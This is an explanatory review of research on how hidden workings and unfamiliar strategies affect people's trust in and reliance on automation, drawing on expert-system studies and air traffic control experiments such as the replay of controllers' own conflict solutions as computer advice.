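# How hidden workings and unfamiliar strategies affect trust in automation

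## What trust, reliance, opacity and strategy mismatch mean

Engineers, psychologists and computer scientists study when people trust and rely on automation, and whether they are right to. Automation here means any technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process, from an autopilot to a program that reads X-rays. People sometimes go along with a machine's mistakes, and sometimes reject its good advice. Researchers' two main explanations for the rejections are that the person cannot see how the machine reached its answer, and that the machine approaches the problem differently from how the person would.

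For example, an air traffic controller may see two aircraft of the same type flying at the same height and speed, one north and one east, on course to reach the same point at the same moment. Her computer recommends turning the eastbound aircraft to pass behind the northbound one. She rejects the advice and turns the northbound aircraft behind the eastbound one instead. Both solutions are safe. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on decision aids for controllers, describes four workable heading changes for a right-angle conflict like this, and changing speed or height gives more options.

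A controller who rejects the program's advice might object that she cannot see why it chose that solution, or that she would have chosen a different one. These complaints need different remedies. Suppose the program turns the eastbound aircraft because the northbound one is on its right, and international right-of-way rules therefore require the eastbound aircraft to give way. Naming the rule on the screen would answer the first complaint, but it would not satisfy a controller who wants the turning aircraft to go west, where her sector is emptier. If the program were changed to turn the northbound aircraft instead, she would probably accept its advice, even though she would know no more about how it decides.

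In practice, opacity and strategy mismatch tend to occur together. Westin notes that conflict-solving programs typically compute one mathematically optimal answer, while controllers settle quickly on a solution that is good enough. A controller who is given a single optimal heading has little to check it against. So when a program's solution differs from hers, she often can't see the reasoning behind it either, and her refusal alone won't show whether she objected to the strategy or to the opacity.

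### Trust and its grounds

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. An air traffic controller, for example, needs trust because the system advising her is too complicated to understand completely and the aircraft are moving. She would have little need of it if she had time to verify every recommendation.

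Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, whereas other writers define it as a willingness to take a risk or as the state of being at risk. They draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, whose model has beliefs shaping attitudes, attitudes shaping intentions, and intentions leading to behaviour if circumstances allow. They argue that if trust meant the behaviour itself, researchers could not separate its effects from those of workload or self-confidence.

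They then sort the evidence that a person can have for trusting a machine under three names:

- **Performance** is how well the system does: whether its past recommendations kept aircraft apart.
- **Process** is how it works: which rule or calculation produces the recommendation, and whether that suits the situation.
- **Purpose** is what its designers built it for, such as saving fuel or sparing controllers work.

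Opacity is the condition in which a user cannot see or infer how a system reached its output. It removes evidence about process but leaves other evidence largely intact. The user still has the system's track record and can read what its designers meant it to do, which can be enough for trust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it on that basis from the start, before they had seen much of its performance. But trust that rests on only one basis is fragile, and Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) point out that established accounts of trust in automation start from an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand the system and predict what it will do.

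People who cannot see how automation works also guess at its process from its performance. An unfamiliar strategy can then reduce trust further, because a controller with nothing else to go on may take an odd-looking recommendation as a sign of a fault when the program is only using a different method. Lee and See report that a gap between what an operator expects and what the automation does can lower trust even when the automation performs well. They also report that small faults with unpredictable effects hurt trust more than a large but constant error, which people could learn to work around.

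The usual remedy for opacity is transparency, which means giving users information about a system's reasoning, current state, confidence or expected results. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, use the term to mean making a system's operation and decisions apparent, often through an explanation. They also describe a driving study by Kunze and colleagues in which a simulated heartbeat showed how certain the automated car was. Drivers with this display took over significantly faster before a collision event than drivers without it, although the display didn't show how the car reasoned. Because transparency can refer to such different kinds of information, a claim that it raised trust means little unless the reader knows what users were shown.

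The goal is for a person's trust to match the system's actual reliability, which is called calibration, rather than for trust to be as high as possible. People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See separately define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes good automation from bad. Someone who feels much the same confidence in a poor system and an excellent one has low resolution, even if that confidence is about right on average.

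### Reliance, and why it departs from trust

Reliance is what a person does with a system, such as leaving the autopilot on or following a recommended heading. Acceptance is agreeing to use a system or to carry out one piece of its advice. In air traffic research, an advisory is a specific action that the system recommends and the user may accept or reject. Accepting advisories and accepting the system are separate decisions, since a controller can reject an advisory and keep the system running. Westin notes that researchers had not established a link between the two.

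In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for reliance that goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate disuse with some paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Experimenters who score advice item by item need narrower definitions, in which misuse is relying on the system when its output is wrong and disuse is rejecting or neglecting output that is right.

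People's trust in a machine does not fully predict whether they will rely on it, because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Someone with many other tasks may rely on an aid without much confidence in it. Self-confidence also matters a great deal. In a study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See cite, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did, since the experimenters had based its performance on theirs.

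People's stated preferences can contradict their behaviour. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they leaned towards automated aids but were more likely to disuse them than human aids, so a questionnaire alone would have predicted their behaviour wrongly.

Reliance also affects trust. People learn about automation largely by relying on it, so an operator who is slightly doubtful at first and refuses to use a system may never see the evidence that would change her mind. A slightly more trusting colleague uses the system, sees it work and trusts it more. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust does not fully recover after a faulty system improves.

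### Same answer, different reasons

A strategy mismatch is a difference between how a person and a system solve the same problem. They may differ in their solution, their reasoning, or both. Air traffic researchers call the opposite strategic conformance, the degree to which a system's problem-solving style matches that of the individual user. The definition refers to the individual user because controllers differ in their strategies. Westin mentions that controllers in Lisbon preferred to turn aircraft while those in Malmö preferred to change the aircraft's altitude, so a program that suits one group may annoy the other.

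Everyone can observe the solution, meaning which aircraft to move, whether to change its heading or speed, in which direction, and when. The reasoning behind it is harder to determine. A controller and a program might both turn the northbound aircraft but for different reasons, the controller because the airspace to the west is empty and the program because that turn adds the fewest miles. Two controllers may also turn different aircraft for the same reason, such as wanting a solution that needs no further monitoring. Westin calls a system's reasoning "apparent" because the user can only infer it from the output, and expects that a person who sees her own solution on the screen will assume the machine chose it for the same reasons she would.

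If he is right, a matching answer can cover up opacity. It also means that an explanation carries some risk, since it may reveal that the machine had reasons she thinks are bad. The four basic combinations look like this for the controller who prefers to turn the northbound aircraft:

| | Same strategy as hers | Different strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible workings** | The computer turns the northbound aircraft and marks the empty airspace to the west as the reason. | The computer turns the eastbound aircraft and displays the right-of-way rule. |
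| **Hidden workings** | The computer turns the northbound aircraft and gives no reason. | The computer turns the eastbound aircraft and gives no reason. |

Much real automation falls in the bottom right-hand cell, where hidden workings and a mismatched strategy explain a refusal equally well. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to hold one factor constant while changing the other. If hidden workings cause refusals, showing the reasoning should raise acceptance even when the strategy remains unfamiliar. If the mismatch causes them, people should welcome a familiar solution without any explanation. The air traffic experiments came close to testing this by replaying controllers' own past solutions as computer advice. Both effects could be real, and one could depend on the other.

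### What the studies measure

Trust scales are questionnaires. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an aid for power-grid operators using a typical trust scale, adapted from one by Madsen and Gregor. After each trial, participants rate their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover the system's reliability and technical competence, whether the user can understand it, and the user's faith in it and personal attachment to it. Because understandability is part of the scale, a study of opacity may find that a display that makes the system easier to understand raises the trust score without changing anything else the participant believes about the system.

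Acceptance rate is the share of advisories that a person accepts. Eloy and colleagues measure reliance by counting the recommendations that participants accept. The count is simple and hard to fake, but it doesn't measure what the person would have done alone. A controller who accepts a recommendation to turn the northbound aircraft may not be relying on the computer if she was about to turn that aircraft anyway. So when a study finds that people accept more advice from a system that solves problems the way they do, they may not be relying on it more, because the system may often recommend what they would have done anyway.

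Weight of advice gets round that problem for numerical judgements. The person makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a dispatcher first expects a delay of 40 minutes, the computer predicts 60, and she settles on 45. She has moved 5 of the 20 minutes toward the computer's prediction, so the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it entirely. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so those cases are excluded. A low weight can be justified, as it would be here if the delay turned out to be 42 minutes.

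To find out whether people rely on the right advice, researchers also need to measure how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. The overall acceptance rate combines responses to both kinds of advice.

### When less reliance is better

Take 100 advisories, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. At first a controller accepts 80 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, 88 in all. Then someone changes the system and she accepts only 82. The same fall in reliance could have come about in any of these ways:

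| | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Total accepted | Disuse | Misuse | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 8 | 88 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| More disuse | 74 | 8 | 82 | 16 | 8 | 76 |
| Less misuse | 80 | 2 | 82 | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| More disuse and less misuse | 77 | 5 | 82 | 13 | 5 | 82 |

Correct decisions are the right advisories she accepts plus the wrong ones she rejects. Their number falls by 6, rises by 6 or stays the same, but the acceptance rate is 82 per cent in every case. A researcher who reports only that rate cannot tell whether the change did harm or good.

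If nine advisories are right for every wrong one, a controller who becomes warier of all of them and rejects ten more at random will, on average, reject nine good ones and one bad one. Greater wariness helps only if the controller has some ability to tell good advisories from bad ones. Eloy and colleagues describe an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones, in which trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections of the system's recommendations, while trust based on reliability led to fewer rejections overall.

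The table also gives every mistake equal weight, although mistakes in real work are seldom equally serious. Accepting a wrong advisory could put two aircraft on a collision course. Rejecting a correct one may delay the controller by only a few seconds if she has a safe solution of her own, as she did with the northbound and eastbound aircraft, but the consequences may be serious if she has none.

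## Expert systems that reasoned differently from their users

An expert system was a program that applied hand-written rules to a particular case. Its builders interviewed specialists, wrote their knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and wrote software to work out which rules applied. A well-known example was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Researchers had an early chance with these programs to study advice whose reasoning the user could read.

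Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company has set aside enough money to cover customers who will never pay. A very small expert system might contain two rules:

- If customers are paying more slowly than last year, their debts have become riskier.
- If the debts have become riskier and the company has not set aside more money, the reserve is probably too small.

When the program concludes that the reserve is too small, it can print both rules, along with the facts that triggered them. This record is exact because the program has no other method. The auditor can see how the program reached its conclusion but may still find its strategy strange. She may have reached her own view by remembering a similar company that failed, or by noticing that one customer owes half the money, and nothing in the rules corresponds to either thought.

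Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989), in *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, argued from earlier psychological research that experts often reason differently from their decision aids. Experienced people tend to picture a problem in space or time, start from the goal, and use short cuts that come to mind when they recognise a situation. The decision aids of the period instead worked upwards from large amounts of data and searched for the best possible answer. Tolcott and colleagues say this difference frequently led experts to reject the aids, but they give no figures.

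Designers could build programs that reasoned more like people, a strategy Philip Slatter called cognitive emulation. He noted that it could conflict with other aims of expert-system design. Designers could instead keep the unfamiliar method and explain it.

### What doctors asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what a computer consultant should be able to do. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors affiliated with the medical school. They marked their agreement with 15 statements, which the researchers scored from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. Five of the statements concern explanation, reasoning and accuracy:

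| A computer consultant should... | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |

The doctors rated explanation highest of the 15 items. They wanted it much more than they wanted a program that thought as they did, and they disagreed less about explanation. They did not insist on perfect accuracy. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, they thought it unlikely that these programs would force physicians to think like a computer.

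On this evidence, hidden workings worried doctors more than unfamiliar ones. Teach and Shortliffe went further and concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. A survey can't establish that, because the doctors were only rating capabilities on paper. The sample also came largely from the area around one university, and only 41 per cent of the doctors the researchers contacted outside the course replied.

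Half of the people who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and they reported knowing much more about computing. This general teaching made the doctors ask more of the technology, raising their average demand rating from 0.44 to 0.72, but did not make them noticeably readier to accept it. The average number of medical uses of computers they would accept rose only from 5.8 to 6.0 out of eight, although Teach and Shortliffe point out that acceptance had little room to rise.

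### The user as data gatherer

Many expert systems controlled the whole consultation and gave an explanation only at the end. *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article by Woods, describes a typical encounter with a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts the session, the program determines which facts to request, and the user supplies them. The program then produces a solution. The user may be able to request an explanation, which in some systems was just the list of rules that had led to the answer, before accepting or overriding the solution.

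Woods objected that this arrangement used the person as an interface between the machine and its surroundings. The user collected data for a line of reasoning she had no part in, and then had to judge the result. Woods quotes a 1984 complaint about programs that lay out integrated circuits. The program does nearly the whole job but leaves five wires unconnected for an engineer to fix. Because the engineer doesn't know why the program placed the other parts where it did, he has to rethink the entire problem.

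The user in Woods's example is also responsible for the outcome, although her only practical choices are to accept or reject the solution. He warned that such users could start rejecting everything, or accepting everything because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Rejecting everything leads to disuse, and accepting everything leads to misuse. A user could instead solve the problem herself and compare answers. Woods thought this plausible, but pointed out that she would then be duplicating the machine's work, when a partner who worked differently might be more useful.

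He also criticised designers who treated acceptance as a problem separate from the quality of the advice. One proposal was to let doctors enter facts they considered important even if the program did not use them. This might have made the program more popular, but it would also have concealed a strategy mismatch, since a doctor would reasonably assume that the program had taken her facts into account.

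Woods was analysing an imagined system, but in 1987 he, Roth and Bennett published research on technicians troubleshooting with an expert system. Tolcott and colleagues report that this work suggested that a shared frame of reference between user and machine is important. Woods, Roth and Bennett stressed that the machine should explicitly show the user its current view of the problem.

It might help if a program showed what it was testing when it asked for information. Suppose it asks a technician to measure a voltage. If the screen shows that the program is testing the power supply, she can object that she replaced the power supply yesterday. If she sees only the request, she can't tell whether the program's reasoning makes sense, or whether it would matter if she checked something else first. A list of the rules it used, shown at the end, would come too late to save her the work.

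### A different method that users understood

Also in 1987, Lehner and Zirk published an experiment in *Human Factors* that varied strategy and understanding separately. The experimenters divided the data for a problem between a person and an expert system so that neither could solve it alone. In some conditions the person and the system followed consistent procedures, and in others inconsistent ones.

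The experimenters also varied what participants knew about the system. Some received no explanation of how it worked. Others received written instructions about inference networks, which link evidence to the conclusions it supports or weakens. They also saw a diagram of a network and a simple example of one working.

Lehner, Tolcott and Mullin later summarised the results. Participants who understood the system's method performed better than those who did not, whether or not it was consistent with their own. They performed best when they understood the method and it was different from their own.

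Tolcott and colleagues took this to mean that people and expert systems can complement each other by using different methods, as long as the person knows the basis for the system's conclusions. One possible reason is that partners who use different methods are less likely to make the same mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. The person would need some understanding of the system's method to know which answer to believe when the two disagree.

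The experiment is weaker evidence about refusals. The system held data that the participants needed, so they could not ignore the system and work alone, as a controller can when she rejects an advisory. Higher performance in these conditions does not show that people would have chosen to take the advice. The participants also were not experts, and had learned a fairly simple task in a brief training session. People have little attachment to a procedure they have just learned, whereas a controller with ten years' practice has settled preferences and often good reasons for them.

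### Air Force specialists and a flawed ranking

Tolcott and colleagues ran a related experiment on experts, eight US Air Force specialists with 2 to 12 years' experience of choosing targets. They examined the output of a simulated program that ranked enemy airbases for attack. The program favoured targets where an attack would, by its estimate, prevent the most enemy flights for each friendly flight required. The specialists had to work out why it had ranked the top three targets so highly on each of three days, by choosing from a list of possible factors. They did not have to accept or reject the ranking.

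All eight heard a briefing on the program, but only four received a one-page summary of its seven steps. The researchers also varied the displays. Half of the specialists had maps and base-by-base tables, which followed an expert's description of how people in their job think. The other half had large tables that compared all the bases at once, as the program did. Two people worked in each combination, so each cell below is out of a possible 86 correct answers:

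| | Displays that suited the specialist's approach | Displays that suited the program's approach |
|---|---|---|
| **With the summary** | 47 | 64 |
| **Without the summary** | 46 | 50 |

The specialists who had the summary answered 65 per cent correctly, against 56 per cent for the others. Those using displays that followed the program's approach answered 66 per cent correctly, against 54 per cent with familiar displays. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with two people in each cell, one unusually good participant could have produced much of either difference. The results are consistent with Lehner and Zirk's but add little evidence. They do give some reason to doubt that a display built around the user's own way of thinking will help her understand a program that reasons differently.

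The specialists' behaviour is more informative than their scores. They typically produced their own solutions, often using different criteria from the program's, and then questioned the program's solution, sometimes with good reason. After scoring the answers, the researchers noticed that the program gave a high value to attacking unsheltered aircraft whenever a base had only one or two of them, which they wrote contradicted any reasonable answer.

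The flaw also affected a second task, in which the specialists ranked the parts of each airbase by their importance to the program's plan. The researchers scored these answers against the ranking implied by the program's ratios. A specialist who sensibly put a couple of parked aircraft near the bottom therefore scored lower on understanding, and the researchers reanalysed the results without that item.

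### Understanding a system and agreeing with it

Designers widely assumed that explanations would win users over. According to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, people had taken the need for them for granted ever since MYCIN, without a theoretical basis for why users would want them. Expert systems could offer at least three kinds, which the auditor's program can illustrate:

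- A **trace** lists the steps that led to the conclusion. The program prints the rule about slow payment, then the rule about the reserve.
- A **justification** gives the reason for believing a step. Customers who have fallen far behind are less likely ever to pay, so a company with more of them should expect larger losses.
- A **strategy** explanation describes the overall plan. The program looks for a general change in how quickly customers pay before it examines individual accounts.

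Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared three kinds of explanation in a laboratory. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that performed diagnostic auditing tasks. Explanations could make its advice more acceptable, and justification was the most effective at changing the auditors' attitudes towards the system.

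A plausible reason is that a trace only repeats the rule an auditor doubts, whereas a justification gives her a reason to believe it. A strategy explanation might show her why the program asks its questions in an odd order, but she could understand the plan and still think the rule is wrong.

Ye and Johnson expected their results to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive reason is risky in such fields, because the user has few other ways to discover that the conclusion is false.

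Tolcott and colleagues had instead measured whether people could say how a program reached its answer. A specialist who follows the seven steps may see why the program values two parked aircraft so highly, and reject the recommendation for that reason. An auditor may accept a conclusion because its justification sounds right, even though she could not reproduce the method behind it.

Later research often combined ratings of understanding and faith in a single score. Wenskovitch and colleagues, for example, used a trust scale that does this. If an explanation helped users understand a bad method, their understanding ratings would rise and their faith ratings would fall, so the total might not change.

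## Air traffic controllers offered their own solutions in disguise

Researchers later studied strategy mismatch among air traffic controllers. En-route controllers keep aircraft apart between airports. A conflict occurs when two aircraft are on course to come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. Engineers have spent decades building aids that detect conflicts or suggest how to resolve them, but controllers have rejected several of these aids or used them for other purposes.

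### A conflict detector that replaced paper

One of these aids was the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which the MITRE Corporation developed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It predicts each aircraft's path from its flight plan, its radar track and the weather, and warns of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. A controller can also enter a proposed change and see whether it would cause a conflict before instructing the pilot.

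Westin cites a study by Bolic, who concluded that controllers rejected URET in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed conflicts. They felt it was too slow, since its advice often came after they had spotted the conflict. They used it instead to amend routes and to replace flight strips, the paper slips for tracking each flight.

Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005), in *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, saw much the same when they observed controllers at four American centres. URET had replaced paper strips, but controllers did not use it much to plan or evaluate flight paths. The researchers also interviewed 21 people about the system's design. The developers had concentrated on how to build the tool and had thought little about whether controllers' work included planning so far ahead. The training the researchers watched taught controllers how to operate URET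 but not how to fit it into their existing work.

Controllers accepted at least part of the tool. According to Walker (2004), in *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites*, they used its route-amendment function most, because they could point and click where they had previously typed. At the two centres that had the prototype, route changes saved about 1,000 nautical miles a day in mid-1999 and about 10,000 in January 2002. These figures come from URET's developer and include changes that controllers made without the tool. The FAA had also ordered controllers to use URET's aircraft list as their main source of flight data, so their use of the list is weak evidence that they liked it.

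URET is also an imperfect example of strategy mismatch. It mainly checked solutions that controllers thought of themselves, so they complained about when it intervened and how it fitted their work, rather than which aircraft it suggested turning.

### A ranked list of solutions

The Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA), a project of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, did propose solutions. Its designers tried to avoid a mismatch by collecting controllers' own rules of thumb in a library. They aimed to offer about four good solutions that would suit most controllers.

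Flynn and Kauppinen (2003), in *CORA*, describe how the program generated and ranked its suggestions. For each type of manoeuvre (a change of heading, height or speed), it found the smallest change that an aircraft could fly to resolve the conflict. That minimum defined a range of paths, and any flyable path in the range counted as a solution if it eventually returned the aircraft to its original route. The program calculated a "quality index" for each solution and showed the best change of heading, speed and height. The developers considered basing this index on factors such as the extra distance, the number of instructions the controller would have to give and whether she would have to coordinate with anyone else.

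Experienced controllers liked CORA overall in small tests. But Westin reports that they often checked the quality of its solutions and sometimes doubted that a suggestion would resolve the conflict. They also spent a lot of time searching its list of solutions for one they preferred.

Showing the predicted paths might have resolved controllers' doubts, but it would not have shortened their search for a solution. A longer list is more likely to include the solution a controller wants, but takes longer to read. Preferences also varied between control centres, so a ranking that suited controllers in Lisbon could put the solution favoured in Malmö well down the list.

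### Best answers and good-enough ones

A program can only find the best solution if someone defines what "best" means, usually as a cost to minimise. Take the two aircraft meeting at right angles. Suppose that turning both slightly adds 3 miles to their journeys but requires 4 minutes of monitoring, while turning one behind the other adds 5 miles and requires no monitoring afterwards. A simple cost function would be:

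cost = extra miles + *w* × minutes of monitoring

Here *w* is how many extra miles a minute of the controller's attention is worth. The double turn counts as 3 + 4*w* extra miles and the single turn as 5, so the single turn is better whenever *w* is more than 0.5. A program designed to save fuel might use a *w* of zero and recommend the double turn every time. A busy controller would probably set it much higher. Westin notes that controllers often favour turning one aircraft behind the other because they can then stop watching the pair, although some prefer to share the detour between both aircraft.

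Adjusting *w* would bring the program's solutions closer to the controller's but would not make it choose the way she does. She may take the first option that is safe and easy to manage. Two controllers with identical standards can then reach different solutions because they thought of the options in a different order, and neither solution has to score best on any formula.

In a paper for the CORA project that Westin summarises, Kirwan and Flynn give arguments for and against making programs imitate controllers. They say controllers would find such a program's suggestions sensible, could quickly infer the reasons for them, and would notice more easily when the system had gone wrong. The strategies would also have proved reliable over time. But they also say that a program that only does what controllers do may have no advantage over them and will make the same mistakes. Controllers may also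 differ too much for one strategy to suit them all, and their strategies are difficult to collect because experts find it hard to explain what they do.

Westin describes some evidence for the claim about noticing failures. Goodrich and Boer designed an adaptive cruise control that copied how skilled drivers brake, regulate their speed and keep their distance. Their experiments indicated that this helped drivers detect the system's limits and take back control. If the car normally brakes as she would, a driver can tell when it brakes too late. But she is less likely to notice an error that she would have made herself.

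The objections about variety and about experts' inability to explain themselves apply mainly to a library built for a whole group. If a program copied what one controller did, nobody would have to ask her why she did it or find a strategy that suited her colleagues.

### Recording controllers and replaying their solutions

A European research project called MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) began in 2011 to study whether controllers would accept more advanced automation. In *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies*, a paper from the project's first year, Westin, Hilburn and Borst pointed out that CORA's designers could never guarantee that the program's solutions would completely match a controller's. The researchers wanted to know whether a complete match would guarantee acceptance. Since no program could provide one, they decided to record each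 controller's solutions and later present them to that controller as computer advice.

They took the idea from a 1987 experiment by Fuld, Liu and Wickens. People doing a visual task were more likely to find fault with automation than with themselves, even when the "automation" was a replay of their own work.

Hilburn, Westin and Borst published the controller experiment in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2015), and Westin describes it at greater length in his thesis. Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve were working en-route controllers, three were near the end of their training, and one worked in the tower. They averaged 2.5 years' experience, and none had more than ten.

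In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts without advice. After 16 practice runs, each completed 16 scenarios, which lasted two minutes and ran at four times normal speed. The researchers planted one conflict in each scenario and added other aircraft to distract the controllers. They made the 16 scenarios from four originals by rotating the map and renaming the points where aircraft entered and left the airspace, so that controllers would face each problem four times without recognising it.

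The researchers spent the next two weeks preparing the advice. They described each solution by which aircraft the controller had moved, whether she had changed its heading, its speed or both, and in which direction. For each controller, they prepared eight advisories that repeated her own solution to a scenario and eight that used a colleague's safe but different solution to the same conflict. If she had turned aircraft B to the right, for example, the colleague might have slowed down aircraft A.

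In the final week, the same controllers returned to work with what they believed was an automated adviser. Each received 32 advisories, for a total of 512, and half of each controller's advisories were replays of their own earlier solutions. Afterwards, the controllers told the researchers that they had not recognised the replays.

The experimental display was called the Solution Space Diagram. When a controller clicked on an aircraft, a ring appeared around it, with coloured segments marking the headings that would lead to a conflict. Red meant a conflict within two minutes, and yellow meant one in two to five minutes. The controller could drag a line to a clear part of the ring to turn the aircraft, or scroll the mouse wheel to change its speed.

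When advice arrived, the computer beeped, selected an aircraft and drew the suggested heading as an orange line, the suggested speed as an orange ring, or both. A small window showed "accept" and "reject" buttons and a 15-second countdown. If the controller accepted the advice, the aircraft followed it at once. If she rejected it, it disappeared and she could resolve the conflict her own way.

The researchers also varied what happened if a controller did nothing. In one setting the advice lapsed after 15 seconds, and in the other the computer carried it out. Controllers nearly always answered in time, so the settings hardly differed in practice. The researchers found no difference in the results and combined them.

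### What the controllers accepted

The controllers accepted 337 of the 512 advisories, or 65.8 per cent. They accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster:

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 75.0% (192 of 256) | 56.6% (145 of 256) | F(1,15) = 10.6, p = .005 |
| **Agreement** | +0.234 | −0.234 | F(1,15) = 18.1, p = .001 |
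| **Response time** | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds | F(1,15) = 9.6, p = .007 |

The controllers rated their agreement with each advisory from 1 to 100 after the run. The table gives these ratings in standard deviations above or below the average. F compares the size of a difference with how much it varied between controllers, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the source of the solution had no effect.

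All three results are unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 16 controllers, the size of the effect is uncertain. If the acceptance test compared each controller's two acceptance rates, its F value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 30 percentage points for the difference.

Controllers took longer to respond to their colleagues' solutions than to their own, partly because they rejected their colleagues' solutions more often and rejecting advice took longer than accepting it. Even when they made the same decision, they were slower with their colleagues' solutions. They accepted their own in 4.4 seconds on average and their colleagues' in 5.0, and rejected their own in 6.0 seconds and their colleagues' in 7.2.

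Traffic had almost as large an effect on acceptance as the source of the solution. Two of the four scenarios were busy, with between 8 and 14 aircraft in the sector, and two were quieter, with between 3 and 8:

| | Busy scenarios | Quieter scenarios | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 74.6% | 57.0% | F(1,15) = 11.14, p = .004 |
| **Agreement** | +0.157 | −0.157 | F(1,15) = 7.7, p = .014 |
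| **Response time** | 5.1 seconds | 5.7 seconds | F(1,15) = 4.2, p = .059 |

Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have fully evaluated the advice. This did no harm because all the advice was safe, but the same haste with an unreliable system would lead to misuse. The evidence for this explanation is limited because each scenario had its own planted conflict. Something about the conflicts in the two busy scenarios, rather than time pressure, may have led controllers to accept more advice.

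It is unclear whether a familiar solution matters more when controllers are busy. The gap in acceptance was slightly larger in busy scenarios, but the gap in agreement was smaller, at about 0.33 standard deviations compared with 0.61 in quieter ones. That difference in agreement was not statistically significant (p = .095).

### How large the effect was

Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues', a gap of about 18 percentage points. In relative terms, they accepted their own about a third more often. The difference looks larger when measured by refusals, since they refused 73 per cent more of their colleagues' solutions (111) than of their own (64). The percentage-point gap is the easiest to interpret because it means that, for every 100 conflicts, replacing a colleague's solution with the controller's own would lead to about 18 more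 acceptances.

Controllers accepted most of the advice that differed from their own solutions. They also refused a quarter of their own solutions, so mismatch can't explain all the refusals. If they would have refused a quarter of any advice, mismatch accounts for only about 47 of the 111 refusals of colleagues' solutions.

Higher acceptance does not necessarily mean that controllers relied more on the computer, because they may already have been considering the solutions they had used before. That would also explain why they answered faster. The researchers did not measure whether controllers trusted the system more. They presented it as trustworthy from the start so that differences in trust would not affect the results.

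Every advisory would have resolved its conflict, so every refusal was disuse, though it may have been harmless. The researchers reported acceptance, agreement, response time and difficulty, but not whether controllers who refused an advisory then resolved the conflict better or worse than it would have.

The experiment also could not show whether familiarity makes people more likely to accept a wrong solution. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) warns that systems designed to gain high acceptance could become too persuasive, and notes that air traffic control researchers have not widely considered the problem.

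### A match of solutions, not of reasoning

The experiment separated the effect of a familiar solution from the effect of an explanation better than most field evidence can. Advice that matched a controller's own solution appeared on the same display as advice that didn't, and neither came with reasons. The ring showed which headings were safe, but not why the computer had chosen one of them. Controllers still accepted more of the matching advice, so a familiar solution can raise acceptance without any explanation.

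Hidden reasoning may still have contributed to the refusals. If a controller refused a colleague's solution because she couldn't see why anyone would slow down that aircraft, a short explanation might have changed her mind. The experiment could not test this because nobody received an explanation.

The researchers also matched only the visible part of each solution and did not measure what reasoning the controllers attributed to the computer. A controller might have accepted her own solution while assuming the computer had chosen it for different reasons.

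A more serious problem is that the colleagues' solutions may have been worse on average. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of every planted conflict favoured some solutions, for example because they required a shorter detour. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers turned aircraft A, the shorter detour, and 4 turned aircraft B. When the researchers replayed controllers' own solutions, 12 controllers would see the better one. When they showed each controller a contrasting solution from a colleague, only 4 would see the better one. Controllers might then reject more of their colleagues' solutions simply because more of them were worse. All the solutions were safe, but safe solutions can differ in how much distance or work they add.

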